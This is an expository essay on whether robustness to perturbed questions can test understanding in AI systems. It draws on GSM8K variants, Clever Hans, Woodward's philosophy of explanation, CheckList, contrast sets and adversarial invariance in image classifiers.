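# Can robustness to perturbation serve as a test for machine understanding?

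## What is a perturbation test, and what would it be testing for?

A perturbation test checks whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system still answers a question correctly after a slight change to the question. The change, or perturbation, might be a new wording, a different name or number, or an extra sentence. People run these tests because a system can answer correctly for reasons that have little to do with understanding the question.

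Most of the recent argument about such tests concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT. To make one, developers train a large neural network to guess the hidden parts of sentences in a huge collection of text that includes much of the web. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe the result as a statistical model of how words and phrases correlate. Language researchers disagree about whether a model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language in some non-trivial sense. In a 2022 survey of 480 of them that the paper cites, 51% agreed that it could and 49% did not.

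The standard way to measure a language model is with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. GSM8K, for instance, has more than 8,000 grade-school word problems, 1,319 of them for testing, and they require only the four basic operations of arithmetic. Because the questions are on the web, where much of the training text is also found, they or close variants of them can end up in a model's training data. This is called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also counts paraphrases, translations and online discussions of the questions as contamination, and *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that new benchmarks soon appear in forums, repositories and other datasets.

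*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-source models, describes a search of the training data for any run of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that also occurs in a benchmark question. The worst-affected part of the data had matches in 0.026% of its documents, and the developers removed them. This kind of filter catches copies but can miss reworded questions, and a model may score well without having seen even a reworded version. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell lists "approximate retrieval" among the reasons why scores mislead. The model pieces an answer together from similar questions and answers in its training data, without having the general ability being tested. Psychologists would say that such a test lacks construct validity, meaning that it doesn't accurately measure the general ability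 it is meant to measure.

### One word problem, several versions

Here is a shortened problem from GSM8K. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, uses four in muffins, and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. How much does she make in a day? She sells 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs, so the answer is 18 dollars.

*GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) contains eight variations on every GSM8K test problem, and most of the rows below follow its versions of this problem. The change of names follows *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers.

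| Version | What changes | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 18 dollars |
| Paraphrase | The same facts in other words | 18 dollars |
| New names | Janet becomes Amina, the ducks become hens | 18 dollars |
| Irrelevant clause | Two more eggs feed her parrot, but a neighbour replaces them | 18 dollars |
| Extra step | Two more eggs go into a hair mask | 14 dollars |
| New numbers | 20 eggs, five eaten, six baked, 3 dollars each | 27 dollars |
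| Reversed question | She makes 18 dollars; what does an egg cost? | 2 dollars |
| Missing fact | The problem no longer gives the number of eggs laid | None; the model should say so |

The paraphrase, the new names and the parrot are answer-preserving changes, so the correct answer is still 18. The other edits are answer-changing. The parrot and the hair mask are useful to compare because both add a sentence about two more eggs, and a solver has to follow what happens to those eggs to see that only the hair mask changes the answer.

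Robustness means continued success across both sorts of change. It requires more than invariance, which means giving the same answer before and after a change. A program that printed "18" every time would be invariant but wrong on half the table. Brittleness means succeeding on the familiar version but failing after small changes. In an example from Mirzadeh and colleagues, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. He has 190 kiwis, including the small ones. Two models from 2024, o1-mini and Llama3-8B, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

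Clean perturbations are hard to write. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 draft their variations, and human annotators had to revise almost 19% of them, sometimes because a sentence meant to be irrelevant had changed the answer. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) raises a related objection to GSM-Symbolic, that if names, numbers and steps all change together, it is hard to tell which change caused a drop in the score. Its own variations change the wording but keep the numbers and logic the same.

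### Does what understand what?

Suppose a model gets the whole table right. To ask whether it understands, we have to say which system we mean and what it is supposed to understand. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on philosophy and cognitive science, therefore puts every such question in the form "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T a target.

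They distinguish four levels of system that S could be. A base system is a whole class, such as language models in general. A trained system is one finished model. An embedded system is that model with outside help, such as a web search or a person who prompts it to work step by step, and a distributed system is the model and its helper taken as a unit. The level affects what a test result can support. Two trained systems from 2024 made the kiwi mistake, and concluding from it that language models cannot understand arithmetic is a claim about the base system, which needs further argument.

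We need to take the same care with T, which could be Janet's problem, all problems of that form, arithmetic, or buying and selling. The choice of perturbations partly determines which of these a test can assess. Changing the names and numbers tests whether the model can handle the form of the problem, but it reveals very little about whether the model knows what a duck is.

Chen and colleagues sort existing views of understanding into two core families. On model-based accounts, understanding depends on what a system has inside it, such as a representation that mirrors the structure of the target. In a current example, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes that a system understands a property of a target if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, connects to the target in a stable way and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn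 thinks today's deep learning systems often meet this standard but fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding.

On ability-based accounts, understanding consists in what a system can do. One motive for this view is that an inner model seems worthless if it doesn't help the system do anything. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who often misapplies it. Most people would hesitate to say that this person understands the law.

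Either family of accounts can add requirements about causal history or subjective experience. An image classifier may sort certain pictures into "class 949", and on the causal-history view, that class is about strawberries because the training pictures were of strawberries. Subjective experience is at issue when a mother tells her 13-year-old that she doesn't yet know what love is. She means that the girl hasn't felt it, even if she can use the word correctly. Chen and colleagues don't choose among these accounts, and they allow for hybrids. Perturbation tests bear mainly on the two core families. A model could handle every version of Janet's problem and still not satisfy someone who thinks understanding requires the right history or feelings.

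### Two ways to predict a fall

To show why the choice of account matters, Chen and colleagues describe two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. The first, LOOK-UP, has a table of the distances observed after one second, two seconds, and so on. The second, EQUATION, computes the distance from the formula d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula ignores air resistance, which affects the real observations.

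Two imaginary scientists accept all these facts but disagree about whether LOOK-UP or EQUATION understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark chooses LOOK-UP because he thinks test performance is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode thinks performance is only indirect evidence of understanding and that internal structure is what counts, so he chooses EQUATION, which captures how distance depends on time. Further test scores won't settle the disagreement, because it is about how scores relate to understanding.

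But a perturbation can distinguish the two systems. If LOOK-UP's table holds only whole seconds, it has no entry for 1.5 seconds, whereas EQUATION returns about 11 metres. An ability-based account can therefore favour EQUATION too, as Chen and colleagues note, provided the ability in question extends beyond the cases on the first test. Dr Benchmark could still hold that understanding is ability and give up only the idea that one fixed test had measured it.

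The extra requirements give less clear results. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it has a direct causal connection to objects falling through air, so it might count as understanding a narrow target under an account in which history matters. Subjective experience doesn't obviously separate the two systems.

The 1.5-second question provides evidence of understanding on either account. On a model-based account, understanding lies in the internal structure, so the test provides only evidence of it, however many other times the tester asks about. On an ability-based account, the ability is the understanding, but it covers more cases than anyone will ever run, so any actual test is a sample. Chen and colleagues observe that AI researchers already treat benchmarks this way. Researchers who credit a model with "reasoning" mean more than its performance on the few hundred questions in the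 test.

A perturbation test gives evidence on either account, but the inference from that evidence to a verdict is less direct on the model view. On the ability view, LOOK-UP's silence at 1.5 seconds is itself part of its lack of understanding, whereas on the model view it is a symptom that can have several causes. Even the ability view has to allow for slips, since a system may fail on one occasion at something it can do under other conditions. A table with half-second entries would have had an answer at 1.5 seconds and passed the test.

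### Clever Hans

Experimenters used perturbations long before there were computers. In the early 1900s a horse named Hans became famous in Berlin for tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. His owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught Hans to count, read and calculate, and in 1904 an official commission found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran experiments on Hans, which he describes trial by trial in *Clever Hans* (English translation 1911).

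Pfungst kept the questions and the right answers the same and varied what the questioner knew. In one series he showed Hans cards with numbers on them, sometimes so that nobody present could see the number. Hans tapped correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. When shown an 8 that only he could see, Hans tapped 14. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 right. When they repeated the tests and knew the answers, he got 29 out of 31.

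A drop like that could also occur because the horse was tired or upset by the odd procedure, so Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial. In another series, Hans wore blinders throughout, whether or not he could see the questioner. He scored 89% when he could and 6% when he could not, which shows that discomfort from the blinders was not to blame. Pfungst had earlier used blinders that were too small, and in more than a third of those trials nobody could be sure whether Hans had peered round the edge. He scored 72% in the doubtful trials. Counting them as trials without sight would have suggested that he did not need visual signs, a kind of mistake several observers had made.

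The sign was a movement of the head. After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. Mitchell, who presents the case as a model for AI testing, says Hans read facial expressions, but Pfungst found that a questioner standing with his back to the horse could still stop him. Pfungst also asked for 3 plus 4 and deliberately stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14.

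Pfungst had said in advance what each outcome would mean. If Hans succeeded when nobody knew the answer, that "could be the result of a rational process only", and the inquiry would have ended in von Osten's favour. If he failed, he must depend on some outside stimulus, which Pfungst would then have to find. The case is so strong because Pfungst did find it. The fall from 98% to 8% shows that something went wrong in the hard trials, but we need the head jerk to explain what Hans had been doing in the easy ones.

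### From brittleness to a lack of understanding

Something close to this has happened with a language model called BERT. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a benchmark in which the task is to choose which of two statements fits an argument. BERT scored nearly as well as people. Then a research group noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped predict the right choice. When the group altered the questions so that these words no longer helped, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of random guessing. Researchers call reliance on such cues shortcut learning.

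Cases like BERT's might suggest that brittle systems lack understanding, and Mitchell and Krakauer make this inference explicitly. Writing about face recognition, translation and self-driving systems, they call brittleness, meaning unpredictable errors and a lack of robust generalization, one of the "key indicators of their lack of understanding". They say the field broadly agreed on this until large language models divided opinion, and add that the best language models of 2022 were still brittle.

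In the Janet's ducks example, the inference would be that the model probably didn't understand the original problem, because it solved that problem but failed on a version that anyone who understood the original could manage. The word "indicator" implies evidence, which suits their view, close to the model-based family, that humanlike understanding rests on concepts, meaning internal mental models of things, events and situations. The inference depends most on the premise that anyone who understood the original could manage the new version. They support this premise by arguing that concepts allow people to predict robustly, generalize, and work out what would have happened if things had been different.

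## Why do philosophers link understanding to handling changed cases?

The idea that anyone who understood a question could handle a changed version of it predates language models. Philosophers arrived at forms of it while trying to say what a person gains from an explanation but not from a bare fact.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, compare a novice driver with a mechanic. The driver knows the rule "if the temperature gauge is in the red, pull over." The mechanic knows that the radiator cools a fluid, which circulates to stop the engine overheating, and that a faulty thermostat can block the flow. On an ordinary day, both stop the car when the needle goes red. But suppose the gauge is broken and shows red while the engine is cold. The driver still pulls over, and has no idea what to try next. The mechanic can work out what else would be true if the engine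 were hot, and check.

### What if things had been different?

James Woodward's theory of explanation gives a reason to care about such changes. According to Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, to explain an outcome is to show how it would have differed if the conditions had differed. His main example is a long, straight wire with electric charge spread evenly along it. The strength of the electric field around the wire is

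E = λ / (2πε₀r)

where λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. The formula gives the actual field, but from it we can also work out that doubling the charge would double the field and that measuring from twice as far away would halve it. With the law behind the formula, Coulomb's law, a physicist can find the field for a coiled wire or a charged sphere too. The derivation also makes clear what is irrelevant, such as whether the wire is copper or iron. Woodward calls these "what if things had been different" questions, and he thinks that answering a range of them is both necessary and sufficient for explaining something.

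Knowing a correlation isn't always enough to answer such questions, even when it seems to be. A barometer reading falls before a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. In one sense, there would have been no storm if the reading had been different, but nobody can stop a storm by moving the barometer's needle. Woodward therefore counts only changes made by an intervention, which changes the supposed cause, affects the outcome only through that cause, and is not correlated with the outcome's other causes. The gauge in the engine example is like the barometer. Pushing its needle back to the middle leaves the engine as hot as before, whereas freeing a stuck thermostat cools it. Someone who had learned only that the needle and the heat go together would predict well until somebody tampered with the needle.

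Woodward calls a generalization "invariant" if it continues to hold under some range of interventions. He means that the relationship stays the same while the answers change, unlike the invariance of a program that prints "18" whatever the question. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" may be true, but it isn't invariant, because a penny put in the pocket would not become a dime.

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, argue that one explanation is deeper than another when its generalization holds under more interventions. A simple formula might relate a plant's height to the total water and fertilizer it gets. The formula explains a little, but it fails if a gardener saves up the water and pours it all on during the last day of the season. A theory of how plants grow would still hold under that change and many others. Hitchcock and Woodward insist that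 depth depends on the range of other states of the same object that a generalization covers, rather than on the number of other objects it fits. The mechanic's understanding is therefore deeper the more alterations to this engine she can follow, and having fixed the identical fault in a thousand identical cars would add very little to it.

They also consider a formula that is right only here and there. Galileo's law of free fall is h = at², where h is the height of the fall, t is the time it takes and a is a constant. Hitchcock and Woodward rig it:

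h + (h − h₀)(h − h₁) … (h − hₙ) = at²

At each of the heights h₀, h₁ and so on, one of the brackets is zero, so the product is zero and the formula gives the same result as Galileo's. The formula is wrong at every other height. They compare it to a broken watch that is exactly right twice a day, and they deny that it explains anything, even the fall of an object dropped from one of those heights. They therefore require a generalization to hold for all the values in some neighbourhood of the actual one. LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances with entries for whole seconds only, would not meet this requirement. The requirement is also a good argument for testing with small changes, because a system that is right only at scattered points will go wrong close to them.

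### Grasping how the parts depend on one another

A textbook can contain an explanation that nobody understands, so Woodward's theory of explanation needs an account of what it takes for a person to understand one. Philosophers usually say that the person "grasps" or "sees" the explanation. In *Understanding*, Grimm (2009) tries to replace this metaphor with an ability. He thinks mental grasping is more like moving one lever in a system and watching what happens to the others than like seizing a baseball. On this view, grasping how a system's parts depend on one another means being able to anticipate whether and how changing one part would change another.

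In his example, a woman in a coffee shop bumps her table with her knee and her coffee spills. Someone who understands why it spilled can say what would have happened with a weaker bump or no bump. Someone who wasn't there, but hears from a reliable witness that the bump caused the spill, knows the cause but might be unable to say whether a harder bump would also have spilled the coffee. So a person can know what happened, and even what caused it, without understanding why. To find out whether they understand, one has to ask about a case the witness did not describe.

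*Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, by Grimm, discusses a similar argument that Alison Hills makes about morality. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer on modern farms, and that someone accepts both the verdict and the reason from a trustworthy authority. This person may still be unable to say whether it is wrong to eat fish, or animals raised in better conditions. Hills concludes that understanding why something is so takes a group of abilities. If p is the fact and q is the reason for it, a person who understands why p can follow someone else's explanation, explain it in her own words, infer p from q, and come up with q when given p. She can also make both of these inferences for a similar but different pair, p′ and q′. The mechanic, who can trace an overheating engine to a thermostat stuck shut, should also be able to trace an engine that never warms up properly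 to a thermostat stuck open.

Philosophers disagree about how many such questions a person has to get right. Duncan Pritchard describes a child whose house has burned down and who learns from the fire chief that faulty wiring was the cause. Pritchard denies that the child understands why the house burned down, since the child has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Grimm thinks the child understands a little if he sees that the house would still be standing had the wiring been sound, though the fire chief understands much more. Similarly, Grimm thinks he understands why his eyes water when he chops onions, although a chemist could name the sulphur compounds responsible and predict which other vegetables would have the same effect. If ignorance of the compounds meant no understanding at all, ignorance of the physics beneath the chemistry might disqualify the chemist too. Grimm's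 answer seems better, but if understanding comes in degrees, a test with only two outcomes can't show how much a model understands.

The philosopher of science Henk de Regt (2015) holds that understanding a phenomenon consists in the ability to use a theory to predict how the system will behave. In an earlier paper that Grimm quotes, de Regt says that someone who understands a theory can recognize its characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations". The mechanic can tell, without computing the temperature, that an engine with a weak pump will run hotter on a long climb. De Regt also holds that the theory need not be true, as long as scientists find it intelligible enough to build models with. Grimm, by contrast, reserves "objective" understanding for people whose picture of the world is more or less correct. A perturbation test is closer to de Regt's view, since it checks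 the predictions but not the accuracy of the picture behind them.

### How much success makes an ability?

Even good mechanics misdiagnose some engines, so an account based on abilities has to allow for failures. A common approach is to say that someone has an ability if they succeed in a large enough share of the relevant possible situations in which they try. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed this kind of analysis for dispositions in 2008, and Romy Jaster later developed one for abilities. We can write the share as a weighted proportion:

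A = Σ w(s)c(s) / Σ w(s)

The sums run over the relevant situations s. The term c(s) is 1 if the person succeeds in that situation and 0 if they fail, and the weight w(s) is larger for situations that matter more. The person has the ability if A reaches some threshold.

In an invented example, an engine can overheat for five reasons, each weighted by how often a garage sees it. An apprentice has learned to spot the two most common faults, while a mechanic can spot all but one rare fault.

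| Cause of overheating | Weight | Apprentice | Mechanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant leak | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Thermostat stuck shut | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Broken fan | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Failed pump | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clogged radiator | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Share with these weights | | 7/10 = 0.7 | 9/10 = 0.9 |
| Share with equal weights | | 2/5 = 0.4 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the same apprentice can diagnose overheating engines under the first set of weights but not under the second. A benchmark of typical questions resembles the first weighting, while a perturbation test gives more weight to cases that such questions rarely include. Two people could therefore agree on every answer a system would give and still disagree about whether it has the ability, because they care about different situations. The formula doesn't determine which situations should count more.

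A single number also doesn't show the pattern of failures. If we let c(s) be a probability, a second apprentice who gets each kind of fault right seven times out of ten would score 0.7 too, but nobody could tell in advance which engines he shouldn't be given.

The situations relevant to judging a disposition must extend beyond the ones an object happens to be in. A fragile glass packed in foam won't break if someone drops it, but it is still fragile. Philosophers say that the foam masks the disposition to break. If we counted only situations in which the glass is packed, it would almost never break, and we would wrongly call it sturdy. Similarly, a mechanic with a fever might misdiagnose every car that comes in today. Her performance, meaning what she does on this occasion, is then poor even though her competence, meaning what she is able to do, is intact. Chen and colleagues point out that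 performance can also exceed genuine ability.

People could use masks to excuse any failure, but in the glass's case we can check by removing the foam and dropping the glass again. Anyone who blames a failure on a mask should likewise be able to say which change in conditions would restore success.

### Why have a concept of understanding at all?

Queloz and Beckmann explain the link differently, by asking what people use the concept of understanding for. Their argument starts from the division of labour. People depend on pilots, doctors and mechanics, so they constantly have to decide whom to trust and learn from. They need to find robust competence, a reliable ability to succeed across a variety of situations.

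But robust competence is hard to observe. A track record takes work to compile and covers only a small fraction of situations, most of them routine, so a person who has done well so far may still fail in unfamiliar ones. Queloz and Beckmann argue that some robust competence rests on a mental model, an internal representation that preserves how the parts of a domain relate to one another. Probing for a model is much quicker than watching someone work for years. A customer can ask the mechanic to explain the principle, ask what would happen if the thermostat jammed, or bring her a particularly difficult engine. Queloz and Beckmann's Proxy Hypothesis is that the concept of understanding developed as a proxy for robust competence, because picking out people who have the model helps others find people who are robustly competent.

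They use information theory to explain why having a model should help with new cases. Let L(M) be the length of the shortest description of a model M, let L(D) be the length of the data when recorded without any model, and let L(D|M) be the length of whatever still has to be recorded once the model is available. The model compresses the data if

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

For a long string of the form ABABAB, "repeat AB" is a much shorter description than the string itself, and it also predicts the next letter. But a learner has only past data, and superficial correlations can shorten the description of that data, L(D_past|M), without shortening the description of future data, L(D_future|M). Success on past cases might therefore come from superficial correlations or from regularities that continue to hold. A changed case helps a tester tell which, because it is a piece of future data.

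Other philosophers see no need for a proxy. Robert Brandom treats understanding as practical mastery, so a student of mathematics should practise the moves until he has mastered them rather than wait for an "inner light". Philipp Koralus says that competence is what matters in the notion of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann object that two people can have the same track record and yet differ in ways that matter for new cases. But two people who would do differently on new cases also differ in competence, even if nobody has noticed yet, so Brandom and Koralus can also say that only one of them understands. Queloz and Beckmann have a stronger example in Achilles, whose robust competence in battle comes more from his strength, speed and reflexes than from understanding. Brandom could reply that he means mastery of inferences, which is not what makes Achilles formidable.

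The choice between these views affects how much a tester can conclude from a few questions. If understanding is competence, a handful of correct answers is weak evidence about situations unlike the ones tested. If understanding is a mental model that produces competence, a few well-chosen questions may be enough to reveal the model, which then gives grounds for expecting success elsewhere. This makes the Proxy Hypothesis attractive for perturbation testing, but the inference depends on who is taking the test. Queloz and Beckmann write that their signs of understanding work because consistently showing them without a mental model is difficult, "at least for human agents". People have small memories, and the same signs may not be as hard to fake for a system trained on much of the web. We can't settle this from the account of how the concept arose among humans, which is itself inferred from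 what the concept is useful for, without historical evidence that it developed that way.

### The Chinese Room

John Searle would say that handling changed cases doesn't show understanding. In 1980 he imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of instructions. People outside pass in messages in Chinese. The person looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the shapes the book prescribes and passes them back. The replies are as good as a native speaker's, but the person doesn't understand a word of them. Searle concluded that a computer can't understand Chinese merely by running a program, since the person has everything that running a program provides.

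Adding perturbations to the conversation doesn't affect this argument. It assumes that the replies are always as good as a native speaker's, so they stay good when someone rewords a question or asks what would have happened if the story had gone another way. The best-known objection is that the person is only one part of a system that includes the book and the notes, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though the person doesn't. Searle answered that if the person memorized the book and worked outdoors, the system would contain nothing beyond him, and there would still be no understanding. Defenders of the objection think this begs the question, since the person might then be running a second system whose understanding he doesn't share.

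Other philosophers doubt that behaviour is enough because they think understanding involves conscious experience. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and then sees the two to scale as a bowling ball and a peppercorn. Seeing them seems to add something, which may be a deeper understanding of the same fact or a different kind of understanding that a system without consciousness could never have.

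Searle's argument, if it works, shows that handling changed cases is not sufficient for understanding. It gives no reason to think that someone could understand Chinese and still be confused by every rewording. Someone who accepts the argument can therefore still treat brittleness as evidence against understanding, but should not treat robustness as proof of it.

### The shaman and the lucky reader

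Some people seem to understand something but would go wrong if the circumstances were slightly different. Grimm adds a visiting shaman to his coffee shop example. The shaman sees a knee hit the table and the coffee spill, but believes he caused the spill by willing it. He has good but misleading evidence that he has such powers, perhaps because people have always humoured him. His story fits his other beliefs, and he readily answers what-if questions: if he hadn't willed it, the cup would have stayed upright. Grimm says the shaman has subjective but not objective understanding. The shaman is right about the actual spill but wrong about a nearby case in which the knee hits the table and he wills nothing. He lacks counterfactual competence, the ability to say correctly what would follow if things had been different. Because someone can answer what-if questions fluently but wrongly, the tester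 has to know the right answers independently.

A case from Jonathan Kvanvig and Pritchard challenges this link. In a room full of history books, all but one are full of lies. A reader happens to pick up the accurate one and learns from it why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America. He could easily have picked another book and got everything wrong. Many philosophers think this much luck would prevent him from knowing what he has read, but Kvanvig and Pritchard think he still understands it. If they are right, a person can understand something even though he would have failed in most nearby circumstances.

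The case is less of a threat to the link than it looks, because the reader's beliefs and the questions he is asked can vary separately. In the nearby circumstances where he fails, he has read a different book and has different beliefs. If we hold his present beliefs fixed and change the questions, asking for example what might have happened had the Comanche been poorer riders, he may do very well. Grimm makes a related point about someone who knows how to fix a computer. We would still say he knows how after learning that he picked up the skill by luck, since we care about whether he has the ability now. A perturbation test likewise holds the finished system fixed, however it came to be that way, and changes only the questions.

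## When should an answer stay the same, and when should it change?

A tester who changes a question also has to work out whether the correct answer changes. In the Janet's ducks problem, adding the parrot didn't change the correct answer, but adding the hair mask did, so the tester should require the same answer after the first edit and the new correct answer after the second.

Let x be a question, a(x) its correct answer and m(x) the model's answer. A change t is answer-preserving if a(t(x)) = a(x). If the model was right to begin with, it should then repeat itself:

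m(t(x)) = m(x), whenever m(x) = a(x)

The condition is there because a model that was wrong before the change deserves no credit for being wrong in the same way afterwards. A change s is answer-changing if a(s(x)) ≠ a(x), and after it the model should give the new correct answer:

m(s(x)) = a(s(x))

When an edit changes the correct answer, the model's answer has to change to the new correct one. A model that says 15 dollars instead of 14 in the hair mask version has reacted to the edit but is still wrong.

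### Scoring both members of a pair

A hypothetical system has memorized the right answers to 50 word problems. For any input, it finds the stored problem with the most similar wording and prints that problem's answer. A tester writes two new versions of each problem, one that preserves the answer and one that changes it. The system passes all 50 answer-preserving versions and none of the 50 answer-changing ones. Someone who tested it only with paraphrases and new names would think it perfectly robust.

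Averaging over both kinds of item doesn't reliably expose the system, because its score equals the share of answer-preserving items. It gets 50% on an equal mix, and 90% if the tester writes nine paraphrases for every real change. A weak solver that can do only half of the problems, but can do those in any version, would get about 50% on either mix.

| System | Answer-preserving | Answer-changing | Average | Both right |
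|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats stored answers | 50/50 | 0/50 | 50% | 0/50 |
| Solves half the problems | 25/50 | 25/50 | 50% | 25/50 |
| Solves all the problems | 50/50 | 50/50 | 100% | 50/50 |

The last column gives a point only when the system gets both versions of a problem right. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the paired score over n problems is

P = (1/n) Σ c(t(x)) · c(s(x))

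Because the two terms are multiplied, a success on the paraphrase can't make up for a failure on the altered version, and P can't exceed the lower of the two separate scores. Pairing also lowers the score from guessing. If the correct answer flips between yes and no, a system that always answers yes gets half of the items right but none of the pairs, and one that guesses at random gets about a quarter of the pairs. A system that had memorized both versions would still get a perfect score.

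### CheckList and contrast sets

Language researchers were building both kinds of test before chatbots became popular. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presented CheckList, a method that borrows from software engineering. Engineers use "metamorphic" tests to check how a program's outputs relate to one another, which is useful when nobody has worked out the correct output for each input.

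A CheckList invariance test changes the input in a way that shouldn't affect the output. In late 2019, Google's commercial sentiment analysis service failed 20.8% of the tests that replaced one place name with another in tweets to airlines. A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the output in a certain direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet shouldn't make its rating more positive, but Google's service failed 34.6% of the tests that added negative phrases like this.

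A system that gave every tweet the same rating would pass both tests. Some of CheckList's other directional tests are stricter because they specify the new answer. In one task, a model decides whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. If the tester replaces a name in both questions, the verdict should stay the same, but if the tester replaces it in only one, the questions are no longer duplicates. BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, scored about 91% on the ordinary test. They failed about three times as often when only one name changed (35.1% for BERT and 30.1% for RoBERTa) as when both names changed (11.8% and 9.4%).

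*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) introduced contrast sets and, with them, paired scoring. An expert takes a test question and makes small edits that usually change the correct answer, much as the older Winograd schemas change one word to alter what a pronoun refers to. A model gets credit for the set only if it answers the original and all the edited versions correctly.

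One of their ten contrast sets tests parsers, programs that work out the grammar of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser was right about 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the edited sentences, but it got both right in only 17.3% of the pairs. If its successes on the two versions were independent, it would get both right in about 30% of pairs (0.647 × 0.460). The lower score suggests that the parser often made the same choice whatever followed "with", and so got one sentence right and the other wrong. For film reviews, BERT scored 93.8% on the originals and 84.2% on the edited versions, and got both right 77.8% of the time. That is close to the 79% expected if the successes were independent, so the paired score doesn't suggest that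 BERT often gave both versions the same answer.

The edited questions might have been harder than the originals. To check, the researchers answered questions that their colleagues had written for four of the datasets. The researchers' scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, much less than the models' scores did on most of the datasets.

### Image classifiers that were too stable

Computer vision researchers came to the same problem from the opposite direction, after years of studying adversarial examples, in which an attacker alters a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet the classifier changes its answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that classifiers also ignore changes that matter. They call a change "semantic" if an "oracle", such as a human judge, would give the new picture a different label, and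 a "nuisance" if the oracle would give it the same label.

Researchers built a network that can also run backwards, so that they could find pictures it wrongly treats as alike. They took the category scores from one picture and all the remaining information from another, then computed the picture that would produce both. The result looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for 1,000 categories as the first. They attribute this to the usual training objective, which encourages a network to use some of the features that predict the label but not the rest.

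Training a classifier to ignore small distortions can make this worse. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained this way were more vulnerable to label-changing edits than classifiers that were not. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One model was mathematically guaranteed to keep the right label on 87% of the test images however anyone changed the pixels, provided that no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers edited digits by hand within this limit, trying to make people see a different digit. On the edited images, the model agreed with people only 12% of the time, about what it would get by guessing.

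The guarantee was sound, but it covered changes that turned one digit into another. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns image x into a different digit, and suppose a model learns to ignore all changes up to size ε. If ε is smaller than ε*(x), a larger distortion that leaves the digit readable may still fool the model. If ε is larger, the model has to ignore some changes that produce a different digit. In one example, changing only 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5.

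Distance in pixels doesn't match how different two images look to people. A better measure would always place images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, since anyone who had it could label a new image by copying the label of the nearest labelled image. So a tester can't expect a simple formula to separate relevant changes from irrelevant ones.

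### Language models that kept the old answer

In a well-known riddle from the 1970s, a boy and his father are in a car crash, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy—he's my son!" The usual solution is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine rewrote the riddle to say that the surgeon was the boy's father. Mount Sinai reported in July 2025 that some commercial chatbots still answered that the surgeon must be his mother. In the traditional version of a second case, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child. The researchers changed the story so that the parents had consented, and many models still recommended overriding the refusal. The researchers ran each question ten times on seven models, according to the paper as quoted in Mind Matters (2025).

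Psychologists call this kind of fixation on a familiar solution the Einstellung effect. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* describes medical questions designed to provoke it. In one, the patient had no brain, but GPT-4o still took an abnormal recording of brain activity as a sign of possible bleeding in the skull.

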